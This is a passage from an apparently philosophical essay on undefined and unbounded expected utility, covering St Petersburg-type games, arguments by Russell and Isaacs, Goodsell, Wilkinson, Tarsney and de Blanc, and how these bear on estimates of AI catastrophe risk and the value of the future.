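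Russell and Isaacs argue that violating the principle leads to bad choices. In their main example, a woman holds A, a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger across town offers to swap it for B, a ticket for a separate St Petersburg game, plus 100. The return trip costs 50. The tickets have the same chances, so the trade looks worth 50 to her. When she arrives, she learns that B has won 16. She now prefers to keep A, which is worth more than 116 to her, and goes home. She would have done the same after any other result, so her choices always leave her 50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

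If she foresees this, she can stay at home, but she still loses money in a variant of the story. The stranger will now visit her, reveal what A has won and offer to exchange it for B for a fee of 100. She knows she would accept the offer no matter what A had won. Before the visit, she considers B minus 100 worse than A minus 50, so she pays 50 to prevent the visit. She could have kept A for nothing by hearing the result and refusing the trade. She would likewise reject advice from a friend who shares her preferences but has seen the result.

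She could resolve in advance to refuse the trade. Russell and Isaacs think this gives up on letting decision theory guide her later choices. Another reply is that her earlier and later selves are different agents who each choose rationally, but whose choices happen to combine badly. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would also undermine the case for Savage's finite principle, which rests partly on avoiding dominated plans and never paying to avoid information. Those reasons apply whether a question has finitely or infinitely many possible answers.

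This is a problem for anyone who accepts unbounded utility but rejects probability cutoffs because of Kosonen's exploiter. The exploiter also relies on a change of preference that the agent can foresee and will pay to prevent.

Russell and Isaacs raise a separate problem, which is that no outcome can be worth exactly as much as the ticket. The ticket is better than every finite prize, but it is certain to pay a finite amount, so anything better than every finite prize is also better than the ticket. This applies even to Ord's infinite values. He values the game at log₂ ω, rounded down, but an outcome with that value would exceed every prize the game could pay, so receiving it for certain would dominate the game.

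### What countable independence allows

Russell and Isaacs show that countable independence requires what they call limitedness, a condition slightly weaker than bounded utility. Limitedness rules out any infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline, but it allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. For example, someone may prefer any increase in her chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, to any increase in her chance of visiting a park. If these and staying at home are the only outcomes, her preferences satisfy limitedness, although no assignment of real-valued utilities can represent them.

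For preferences that are transitive and rank every pair, Russell and Isaacs prove that countable independence is equivalent to limitedness together with ordinary independence. Preferences that meet these conditions can be represented by a list of bounded utilities, where two gambles are ranked by the first utility on which their expectations differ. The list may be infinite, with each utility less important than the last, but it must start with a most important one. A person may therefore give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever, but she may not give each later day priority over the one before, because then no day would be the most important.

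Russell and Isaacs find this structure surprising and are unsure whether to accept it. They discuss Vann McGee's objection that if the value of a long life is bounded, there must be some date so distant that a person should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a snack today. They also consider someone who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided the extension was long enough. These preferences seem reasonable, but they make it possible to construct a St Petersburg game whose prizes are years of life. They conclude that both countable principles deserve some suspicion.

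### Keeping unbounded utility

Goodsell has a similar objection to bounds on utility. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is already very close to the upper bound, and consider two options.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar | n of 100n people survive infancy and live happily |
| No chocolate | One happy person | All 100n people live happily |

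If n is large enough, a bounded theory ranks the chocolate option higher, because the remaining 99n lives add less utility than the bar. Goodsell finds this ridiculous and prefers to give up the countable sure-thing principle.

Goodsell proves that the rest of the standard theory is consistent. His axioms include unbounded utility, transitivity, a ranking for every pair of gambles, Savage's finite sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance. Together they imply independence and the usual expected utility rule for gambles with finitely many payoffs. To prove consistency, he starts with a ranking that satisfies every axiom except the requirement that every pair be ranked. This ranking counts payoffs beyond a cap as equal to the cap, whereas the truncation in Feller's test counts them as zero. One gamble is at least as good as another if its capped expectation is at least as high for all sufficiently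 large caps.

If a gamble has finitely many payoffs, its capped expectation equals its ordinary expected utility once the cap exceeds them all. Independence holds because the capped expectation of a mixture is the weighted average of the capped expectations of its parts. Capping also preserves stochastic dominance, and the dominant gamble has the higher capped expectation once the cap is above a level that it is more likely to exceed.

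The gambles X₁ and Z show why the countable principle fails under this ranking. These are the figures with a cap of 1,000.

| Toss n of the first heads | 1 to 8 | 9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 255/256 | 1/512 | 1/512 |
| Z, capped | 2ⁿ | 512 | 1,000 |
| X₁, capped expectation | 2ⁿ + 1 | 501 | 501 |
| Contribution to X₁ − Z | 0.996 | −0.021 | −0.975 |

In any single case, X₁ moves ahead of Z once the cap is high enough, but no cap is high enough for all the cases at once. Whatever the cap, there is some chance of a longer game in which Z is far ahead, and this exactly offsets X₁'s advantage in the shorter games.

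Of the four conditions, Goodsell can accept unbounded utilities, intermediate mixtures and transitivity. He can also accept any finite number of the replacements that turn G into H, and he can even replace infinitely many outcomes with better ones, since stochastic dominance allows that. But he must reject replacing infinitely many gambles at once with outcomes that are no better than those gambles. Meacham makes a similar distinction when he denies that infinitely many fair bets must preserve a gamble's value.

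Some defenders of unbounded utility would restrict the infinite version of the sure-thing principle instead of abandoning it. They point out that rules made for finite cases may need adjusting for stranger ones, and that every theory has odd consequences for the St Petersburg game. The principle could exclude gambles worth more than any of their possible outcomes. This restriction removes the contradiction in the switching argument, but the woman who travels across town still ends up 50 poorer. It therefore seems best to treat her loss as a drawback of unbounded utility, which we might accept to avoid ranking a chocolate bar above 99n lives.

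Another drawback is that Goodsell's axioms do not imply the expected utility rule for gambles with infinitely many possible payoffs, even when the expectation is finite. For example, a gamble that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has a standard expected value of 2. Its capped expectation is 1.998 at a cap of 10 and stays below 2 at every higher cap, so the ranking just described puts it below a sure payoff of 2. A modified ranking that ignores differences that shrink to zero as the cap rises makes the two equally good and satisfies the same axioms. Goodsell regards the full rule as doubtful because the natural argument for it adds up infinitely many independent contributions and so resembles the countable sure-thing principle.

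### A complete ranking that nobody can write down

Capped expectations leave some pairs unranked. For the alternating St Petersburg game, the capped expectation keeps moving between −2/3 and −1/3 as the cap rises, so it is above −0.5 at some caps and below it at others, however high the cap gets. The symmetry principles would settle this comparison, but Goodsell's basic axioms do not include them.

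Goodsell completes the proof by using an ultrafilter to rank every pair of gambles. Ord uses the same device to decide when two infinite lists represent the same number. Here the ultrafilter determines which sets of caps count as large, and one gamble is at least as good as another if its capped expectation is at least as high for a large set of caps. Goodsell credits this strategy to Luc Lauwers, whose *Why Decision Theory Remains Constructively Incomplete* (2016) uses it to prove that weaker sets of axioms are consistent.

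As in Ord's method, nobody can specify a suitable ultrafilter by an explicit rule. A cleverer proof would not remove this difficulty, because Lauwers showed that completeness requires non-constructive methods. A person can therefore hold that every two gambles have a ranking, but she cannot have a procedure that finds the ranking for every pair. The consistency proof still shows that adding completeness to the other axioms creates no contradiction.

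### Timid, reckless or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas describe a conflict that remains even if we consider only gambles with finitely many possible payoffs. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability of receiving them by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
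|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade seems like an improvement because it multiplies the payoff by ten for a tiny increase in risk. But after 50,000 trades, the person has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. If she prefers each new ticket to the one before, she must either prefer the last ticket to the first or give up transitivity.

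A theory is reckless if, for any sure finite payoff and any positive probability, there is a finite payoff large enough that getting it with that probability is better than the sure payoff. A theory is timid if, in some cases, no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight decrease in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas prove, without assuming expected utility or independence, that any theory that is neither timid nor reckless must be intransitive.

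Bounded utility leads to timidity. If the utility of x extra years is 1 − e^(−x/1,000), the person accepts four trades, which give her a 99.6 percent chance of 10,000 years, and refuses the fifth. She would refuse it even if it offered a trillion years instead of 100,000, because no number of years could make up for the lower probability.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has consequences beyond refusing the devil. Suppose a lottery has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and that on a timid theory, a 9.9 percent chance of saving lives is not better, however many lives it would save. Now suppose the lottery is changed so that, if it succeeds, there is a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1 percent chance of saving 999. This looks like a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by 10 and subtracts one life from the smaller. After 1,000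 changes, the lottery has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. On the timid theory, this is not better than the original lottery, so if the theory is transitive, it also implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness conflicts with plausible dominance principles once gambles can have infinitely many possible payoffs, and that it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every sure finite one. If someone is unsure which theory of value is right and weighs the theories by expected utility, even the slightest confidence in a reckless theory makes her reckless too.

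Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. According to Goodsell, Wilkinson's defence uses scale independence, a principle closely related to the rule that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a ranking unchanged. The devil's offers show why such a rule favours fanaticism. Suppose the person prefers a 99.9 percent chance of 10 years to a sure year. If both payoffs are multiplied by 10, the rule requires her to prefer a 99.9 percent chance of 100 years to a sure 10 years. By independence, she must keep that preference when each option has only a 99.9 percent chance of taking effect, so she accepts the second trade. The same steps commit her to every later trade, and by transitivity she prefers the last ticket to the first.

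A person with bounded utility avoids the problem by rejecting the rule about multiplying payoffs. She accepts a tenfold increase when the payoffs are small but refuses it when they are large. This is reasonable if extra years lose their value for her, but harder to defend when the payoffs are other people's lives.

### What each position gives up

| Position | What it gives up | What follows |
|---|---|---|
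| Bounded utility | Unbounded utility | Timidity: beyond some point, no larger payoff makes up for a slight loss of probability |
| Countable independence, as Russell and Isaacs set it out | Sequences of gambles that keep doubling in value | Much the same limits as bounded utility, although some outcomes may be infinitely better than others |
| Goodsell | The countable sure-thing principle | Dominated plans and paying to avoid information |
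| Meacham | The countable sure-thing principle and completeness | Some gambles have no ranking |
| Vallentyne and Lauwers | The countable sure-thing principle, completeness and the equal ranking of gambles with the same chances | Even gambles with identical chances can be incomparable |
| One infinite value for all gambles with an infinite expectation | Intermediate mixtures and stochastic dominance | Half a chance of a St Petersburg ticket is as good as the whole ticket |
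| Probability cutoffs, using the tail or capping rule | Independence, even for finite gambles | Timidity, and paying to remove a later option |
| Wilkinson's fanaticism | The judgement that a sure good can beat every sufficiently small chance of something better | The last of the devil's tickets is better than the first |
| Intransitive preferences | Transitivity | Each trade is an improvement, but the series as a whole is not |

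## Whether the value of the future has an expectation

Every position on undefined expectations requires giving up some plausible principle. Wilkinson argues that, on some common moral views, we face gambles like the Pasadena game in every choice we make. If so, we can't avoid the problem by treating such gambles as hypothetical.

The argument concerns people who hold three views: that a life counts equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, that one outcome is better than another if the lives in it contain more total value, and that one option is better than another if its expected total value is higher. On these views, even choosing a breakfast cereal is a choice between gambles over the total value of the world, including the distant future. If that total has no expected value, people who hold these views can't use the third to compare two cereals, or to rank saving a child's life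 above doing nothing.

### The bare possibility of a Pasadena game

Someone might one day toss a coin and bring about good or bad events on the scale of the Pasadena payoffs. Since this is logically possible, giving it a probability of zero may seem overconfident. But any positive probability of a Pasadena game would make the expected value over all possible futures undefined.

Wilkinson finds this argument unconvincing for two reasons. First, on some theories of evidence, probabilities should reflect everything a person knows, and we may know that nobody will ever play the game, perhaps because it would violate a physical law. Second, a person can rule out no outcome and still rule out some probability distributions. Suppose someone puts the chance that the future is worth more than n units at 1/2ⁿ, for every n, and treats losses the same way. She rules out no total, however large, but her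 expected value is finite.

### Clusters of life that multiply and die out

Wilkinson's stronger argument starts from a date so distant that our evidence supports no specific predictions about what happens after it. The date might be 1,000 years away or a billion. Giving zero probability to life surviving until then would be far more overconfident than dismissing the Pasadena game.

After that date, Wilkinson models life as a collection of isolated clusters. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant groups of galaxies will eventually separate too fast for events in one to affect another. Life then ends only if separate catastrophes destroy every cluster. In any period, each cluster may found a new one or die out, and Wilkinson assumes that founding a new one is at least as likely as dying out. The size of the total value is proportional to the combined lifetimes of all the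 clusters. The total is equally likely to be positive or negative, since the average life might be happy or miserable.

Mathematicians call this a birth-and-death process. Its exact distribution is complicated, so Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler one, the Aquila game, which has the probability density

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. If b is 1, then a must be about 0.207 for the probabilities to total 1.

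For large v, the density shrinks roughly as 1/v^1.5, so v times the density shrinks only as 1/√v. The contribution of gains up to a limit L therefore grows roughly as √L. It is 12.6 when L is a thousand and 413 when L is a million, compared with 2.2 and 4.4 for the Agnesi game. The losses mirror the gains, so both totals are infinite when there is no limit, and the game has no standard expected value.

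Even if the model has only a low probability of being right, the value of the future has no expectation, because any mixture that includes the Aquila game with positive probability has none, as with the Pasadena game. Adding the value of earlier events does not change this unless those events are strongly anti-correlated with what happens later.

### How much growth the argument needs

One objection is that physics may not allow growth to continue forever. Wilkinson replies that we do not know whether it does, so we should give unlimited growth some probability. He adds that the model does not require endless growth, because an infinite total has probability zero in the Aquila game.

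The second reply holds only if clusters start new ones at exactly the rate they die out. The table shows what the birth-and-death process implies for life that begins with one cluster.

| Founding rate ÷ death rate | Chance that life eventually dies out | Expected total, in average cluster lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | infinite |
| 1.01 | 99% | infinite |

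The expectation in the last row is infinite because life has a 1 percent chance of lasting forever, but Wilkinson sets infinite outcomes aside at the start. Only a ratio of exactly 1 produces tails like Aquila's.

Uncertainty about the ratio makes the argument less fragile than this suggests. Suppose someone considers every ratio between 0 and 1 equally likely. The ratios from 0.9 to 0.99 add 2.3 to her expected total, those from 0.99 to 0.999 add another 2.3, and each further interval of this kind adds the same amount. Her expected total is therefore infinite, even though it would be finite if she knew the ratio. If the value of those lifetimes can be positive or negative, the expected value of the future is undefined.

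The physical limits remain a serious problem. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney treats the heat death of the universe and the speed of light as fairly hard limits on how long civilisations can last and how large they can grow, unless speculative physics provides a way around them. The accelerating expansion that isolates Wilkinson's clusters also leaves each one with a finite amount of matter within reach. Wilkinson mentions the speculative possibility that our descendants might escape these limits by creating and settling "baby universes".

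If the total value were certain to lie within finite limits, its expectation would exist. The argument therefore depends on giving some probability to physics that allows value to grow without limit. Ruling out all such physics is less obviously overconfident than ruling out survival until a distant date. Someone who thinks we know the relevant limits can reject the Aquila game for the same reason Wilkinson rejects the Pasadena game.

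Another objection is that some exotic physical event might destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that such events may be physically impossible. If there is any chance that they are impossible, the future is a mixture of the Aquila game and something else, and its expectation is still undefined.

### Which methods can rank such futures

Wilkinson tests extensions of expected value on five simplified choices. In the fourth and fifth, extinction has a value of 0.

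| Choice | Weak expected value | Relative expectation | Relative invariant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cereals, with the same prospects for the future | no ranking | equal | equal |
| Save a life now, without changing those prospects | no ranking | better | better |
| Make future lives more likely to be good | no ranking | better | better |
| Make survival more likely | no ranking | no ranking | ranked |
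| Several of these changes at once | no ranking | no ranking | ranked |

The Aquila game has no weak expected value because its tails are too heavy. In a thousand plays, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one payoff exceeds a million in size, and a payoff that large moves the average by more than 1,000. The average is more spread out than a single play, not equally spread out as Wilkinson describes it, and its spread grows roughly in proportion to the number of plays.

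The version of relative expectation that lines up payoffs from worst to best handles the first three choices. It fails when the options differ in the chance of survival, for the same reason that it cannot compare the Pasadena game with a sure payoff.

The principal value of the Aquila game is 0. In a 2022 working paper, Wilkinson claimed that this value fails the test of adding a constant to every payoff, but the 2026 article treats it as passing. The later view is correct because, as with Agnesi, the effect of moving the window shrinks to zero as the cutoff M grows, here in proportion to 1/√M.

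Wilkinson's own method cuts both tails by probability instead of by size. If v(P) is the payoff at point P on Meacham's worst-to-best line from 0 to 1, the invariant value is

the limit, as ε → 0, of the integral of v(P) from ε to 1 − ε.

The invariant value of any symmetric gamble is its centre, so the Aquila game is worth 0. Adding 1 to every payoff always adds 1 to the invariant value, even for the symmetric St Petersburg game, which no longer has a principal value after such a shift. To compare two options, Wilkinson applies the same cuts to the difference between their payoffs at each point on the line. The result is the relative invariant value in the table.

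The method assumes that only the chances of the payoffs matter, and that we should cut equal probabilities from both ends of the distribution. Wilkinson defends equal cuts by arguing that no other order of summing always values a symmetrical gamble at its centre.

The method also violates independence. Suppose the positive half of the Aquila game represents a vast good future and the negative half a vast bad one. Doubling the chance of a good future doubles the weight of every gain and moves the cutoff about four times as far out, so the truncated gain roughly quadruples. The method therefore ranks options by the square of the chance of a good future minus the square of the chance of a bad one.

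| Option | Vast good future | Vast bad future | Difference between the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 0.0700 |
| B | 25% | 5% | 0.0600 |
| Half A, half Aquila game | 45% | 40% | 0.0425 |
| Half B, half Aquila game | 37.5% | 27.5% | 0.0650 |

A ranks above B, but mixing each with the same Aquila game reverses the order. Truncating by size would rank B first in both cases, because the truncated gain would be proportional to the chance of a good future.

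In the 2022 paper, Wilkinson suggested that a satisfactory theory must obey independence. The 2026 article accepts the violation, citing his earlier proof that any theory that satisfies independence breaks at least one of several other plausible conditions.

### Unequal tails

Wilkinson agrees that good and bad futures are unlikely to be exactly balanced. People may try to make their descendants happy, and advanced technology may help them succeed, though pessimists may expect widespread misery. He therefore also considers a Skewed Aquila game, in which one tail has more weight than the other.

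The expectation is undefined whenever both tails have some weight, whatever the ratio between them. Even if a good future is 99 times as likely as a bad one, the expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite. If one tail has no weight, the expectation is infinite.

The value of 0, by contrast, depends entirely on giving positive and negative totals equal weight. Suppose the chance of a positive total is 51 percent. With b at 1, cutting 1 percent from each end gives a value of 1.35, cutting 0.1 percent gives 13.7, and cutting one in a million gives about 13,700. As the cut shrinks, the value grows without limit, or falls without limit if the chance is 49 percent.

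Wilkinson accepts that if the game has a positive skew, even the slightest increase in that skew or in the probability of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. He also accepts that if the skew is negative, raising the probability of survival is worse than forgoing any such benefit. He suspects that every faithful extension of expected value has similar implications.

However, the direction of the skew can depend on how one cuts the tails. Suppose a good future is three times as likely as a bad one, but a year of life in a bad cluster is four times as bad as a year in a good cluster is good. For a future of any given size, the expected value is negative, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 for each year a cluster lasts. Adding up the possible futures in order of size gives minus infinity.

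The invariant value is plus infinity. The chance of a loss beyond any distant point falls as one over the square root of the distance, so multiplying losses by four only doubles that chance. The bad tail therefore has a weight of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, against 0.75 for the good tail. Wilkinson's method ranks survival above extinction, although someone who learned the size of the future would prefer extinction whatever the size was. This ranking again violates the countable sure-thing principle.

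One could avoid these problems by giving up risk neutrality, and Wilkinson considers a utility function that grows more slowly than value in both directions. His example, the square root, still grows too quickly for Aquila. The chance of a utility beyond y falls only as 1/y, as in the Agnesi game, so expected utility remains undefined. A cube root works for Aquila but fails for gambles with heavier tails, and only bounded utility works for every gamble.

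### An agent that considers every computable environment

Undefined expectations can also arise without any model of the cosmos. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2018) considers an agent that alternates forever between acting and receiving a perception. An environment is a rule that determines each perception from the agent's actions so far. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, chooses actions in this setting by comparing expected utilities.

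The theorem rests on three conditions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could run.
- Some program can compute a positive lower bound on the probability of each of these environments from its description.
- Utility depends on the agent's perceptions and is computably unbounded. This means that some program can read a finite series of perceptions and guarantee a minimum utility for any future that begins that way, and that these guaranteed minimums have no upper limit.

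De Blanc proves that, under these conditions, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded below, the expected utility is undefined.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on a list produces before stopping. No program can compute a function that stays above B forever. For each of these programs, de Blanc constructs an environment whose perceptions guarantee at least as much utility as the number the program produces. The second condition gives the probabilities of these environments a positive lower bound that some program can compute. B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, so infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, and the sum does not converge to a finite value.

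Learning does not remove the problem. The constructed environments reproduce everything the agent has perceived so far, so its observations are not evidence against them. Comparing two policies by their difference in reward in each environment does not remove the problem either. The constructed environments ignore the agent's actions and reward every policy alike, but a small change to the construction produces environments that give reward only if the agent's next action is a particular one. If two policies differ in their next action, some of these environments reward only the first policy and others only the second, so the expected gains and losses from switching policies are both infinite.

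A prior can avoid the theorem by breaking either of the first two conditions. It could give zero probability to some computable environments, such as those that require more than a fixed amount of computation. It could also make an environment less probable the more utility it offers, but if the probabilities fell fast enough to make expected utility finite, no program could compute positive lower bounds for all of them. The theorem still applies to Ray Solomonoff's prior, which favours simpler programs.

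One can also change the utility function. De Blanc gives an example that is unbounded and uncomputable but has finite expectations, and suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest solution. He thinks the most questionable assumption may be that utility depends on the agent's perceptions, which resembles caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. The moral value of the future does not depend on one agent's perceptions, so the theorem does not directly apply to Wilkinson's question.

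### Dominance with an uncertain background

Tarsney offers a way to rank many options without an expectation. He divides the total value of the world into the value an option adds and a background value the agent cannot affect, such as the value of life in distant galaxies. He then applies stochastic dominance to the total.

Suppose an option has an even chance of saving two lives or losing one, and each life counts as one unit. The option does not dominate doing nothing, because it might turn out worse. Now add an uncertain background, and consider the chance that the total reaches some level x. The option raises the total to x or above if it saves two lives and the background is up to 2 units below x. It drops the total below x if it loses one life and the background is less than 1 unit above x. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the option dominates if the background's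 probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within 3 units.

The general result requires the background value to be independent of the agent's choice and of what the option adds, and total value to be the sum of the two. The background's tails must also be at least as heavy as an exponential distribution's, which excludes the normal distribution. If these conditions hold and each option has finitely many possible payoffs, a wide enough background makes the option with the higher expected payoff dominant.

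Tarsney compares an ordinary gamble with a long shot. Each has a 50 percent chance of causing one death. The ordinary gamble also has a probability p of saving two lives, and the long shot has a probability p of saving 2,000. The table shows how high p must be before each gamble is better than doing nothing. In both dominance rows, the background has a 95 percent chance of lying within 500 lives of zero.

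| Rule | Saving 2 lives | Saving 2,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Higher expected value | 25% | 0.025% |
| Dominance, exponential tails | 25.2% | 0.30% |
| Dominance, Cauchy background | 26.0% | 0.95% |

Dominance restricts an agent's choices almost as much as expected value does for the ordinary gamble, but much less for the long shot. The long shot has a 0.1 percent chance of saving 2,000 lives and an expected gain of 1.5 lives, but an agent who follows dominance may refuse it.

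A larger prize would barely change this. In the lower tail of the exponential background, the risk of losing a life raises the chance that the total is below x by about 0.3 percent in relative terms. A prize can lift the total above x with a probability of at most p, so p must be at least about 0.3 percent, however many lives are at stake. A wider background lowers this threshold.

The last row is the most relevant to undefined expectations. The Cauchy distribution is the Agnesi distribution with a different width, so neither gamble has an expected total value. Dominance still ranks them. The tails of the Aquila game also meet Tarsney's condition.

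Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the world's total value is this wide. He uses a prior that cosmologists have proposed for the size of a finite universe. Under this prior, multiplying a volume by 1,000 makes the universe only 100 times less likely to exceed it, so the expected volume is infinite. Observations cannot rule out the largest universes because their curvature is too slight to measure. If the average life could be good or bad whatever the size of the universe, the total value of the world has no expectation, even without Wilkinson's model of growth.

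On Tarsney's view, someone who knows the value of everything else in the universe may refuse a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or losing one, but must accept it if they are uncertain enough about that value. It is odd that uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect whether someone must gamble on saving lives nearby.

The independence condition also fails in some of Wilkinson's hardest choices. Reducing the risk of extinction changes the probability of a vast future, so that future cannot be treated as a fixed background. In Wilkinson's simplified case, a higher chance of survival makes both extremely good and extremely bad totals more likely. Neither option dominates the other, so an agent who relies on dominance alone may choose either.

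## Arguments from catastrophic and astronomical AI outcomes

People who argue for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe usually appeal to how much is at stake, but their arguments rest on different arithmetic:

- Some multiply a sizeable probability by a large finite loss, such as the deaths of everyone alive.
- Some multiply a tiny change in probability by an enormous but finite number of future lives.
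- Some set no limit on how much value the future could hold.

If the stakes have a finite limit, the standard expected value exists and equals the weak expected value. Weak expected value can therefore make a difference only to arguments with unlimited stakes.

### A sizeable chance of a large loss

Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he is right, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive today is more than 800 million. This argument does not depend on tiny probabilities or on counting future generations.

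A survey published by the research group AI Impacts in September 2026 gives similar numbers. According to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The median was 5 percent in the previous round, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

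These figures are opinions about a combined event, so 10 percent is not the median estimate for extinction alone. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 from people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent of those invited responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. The people who ran the survey think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

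Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven, who took part in an earlier round and later regretted it, told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worries them most, as an open question, and concludes that existential threats are not their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something else.

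The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. In a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave this a 10 percent chance of happening by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and a 2 percent chance if it progresses slowly.

These numbers are estimates, not measured frequencies, and all of them could be far too high. But an argument from a sizeable risk can still hold even if the estimate is far off. If the true chance of extinction were 0.1 percent, a hundredth of Hubinger's figure, the expected number of deaths would still be 8 million.

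### A tiny change in the risk to 10¹⁶ lives

In *Existential risk prevention as global priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives an existential catastrophe would prevent. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom regarded this as conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run on computers. With them included, he estimated 10⁵² lives.

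Even with the lower figure of 10¹⁶ lives, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves an expected 100 million lives. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes Bostrom's calculation and argues that such estimates are inflated.

The expected number of lives saved depends heavily on later extinction risks. Bostrom's estimate covers a billion years, or ten million centuries, with a billion lives in each century. If humanity survives AI but then faces a 1 percent chance of extinction in every later century, it can expect to last about 100 centuries instead of ten million. The expected number of future lives falls from 10¹⁶ to 10¹¹, and the same reduction in AI risk saves 1,000 expected lives instead of 100 million.

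This is a dispute about what the future will be like. The argument has a finite expected value on any of these figures, so weak expected value agrees with the standard theory.

### Why Pascal's Mugging remains

In Russell's version of Pascal's Mugging, a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of the stranger's reward is worth an expected 100 happy days, while Pascal's wallet is worth only one. Because the offer has only two possible outcomes, both finite, its weak expected value is also 100 days, and by that measure Pascal should still pay. If he paid a billion such strangers, he would have only a 1-in-10-million chance of receiving even one reward, but the definition of weak expected value puts no limit on the number of plays. Weak expected value therefore doesn't help someone who rejects the mugger's offer. It also gives a believer in expected value no new reason to pay, because the long-run argument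 works only for someone who already accepts that results after quadrillions of imaginary plays matter to a single choice.

The stranger can also make threats. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory negatively reckless if it ranks many years of certain suffering as better than an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more years. Weak expected value is also negatively reckless if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be.

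Pascal can refuse the mugger without changing how he values gambles if he doubts larger promises more. Suppose he thinks a promise of x happy days has a probability of at most 0.5/x of being kept. Then no promise has an expected value of more than half a happy day, and he keeps his wallet. Weak expected value does not address whether the evidence supports such beliefs.

Arguments from a sizeable risk do not resemble Pascal's mugging, because a 5 or 10 percent chance is not tiny. Bostrom's calculation is closer to the mugging, but differs in that the catastrophe may be quite likely even though any one person's effort is very unlikely to determine whether it happens.

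### One programme, several values

Suppose a safety programme lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5 percent to 4.9999999 percent, a reduction of one in a billion. If avoiding the catastrophe leads to 10¹⁶ good lives and the catastrophe leads to none, the programme saves an expected 10 million lives.

| Method | Value of the programme, in lives |
|---|---|
| Standard expected value | 10 million |
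| Weak expected value | 10 million |
| Principal value | 10 million |
| Relative expectation | 10 million |
| Meacham's and Goodsell's methods | 10 million |
| Cutoff of one in a million, applied to each option's outcomes | 10 million |
| Cutoff of one in a million, applied to the difference between options | 0 |
| Bounded utility, with a scale of 10 billion lives | 200 |

The extensions of expected value agree because neither option has an infinite expected gain or loss. On Meacham's worst-to-best line, for example, the catastrophe takes up the first 5 percent without the programme and one billionth of the line less with it. The programme is better by 10¹⁶ lives over that billionth, so its expected gain is 10 million lives.

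The long-run justification is especially weak here. We would need about a billion separate futures, each with its own programme, before we should expect one programme to prevent a catastrophe. In our own future, 50 million programmes of this size would remove the whole 5 percent risk, so another would have no effect. Their results also would not average out like those of repeated plays, because they would all protect the same 10¹⁶ lives.

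Whether a probability cutoff removes the programme's value depends on how the agent applies it. If she looks at each option separately, catastrophe has a probability of about 5 percent and survival about 95 percent. Both are far above the cutoff of one in a million, so she ignores neither and counts the programme's full value. If she instead compares the options state by state, they differ only in states with a total probability of one in a billion, so she ignores those states and counts no benefit from the programme.

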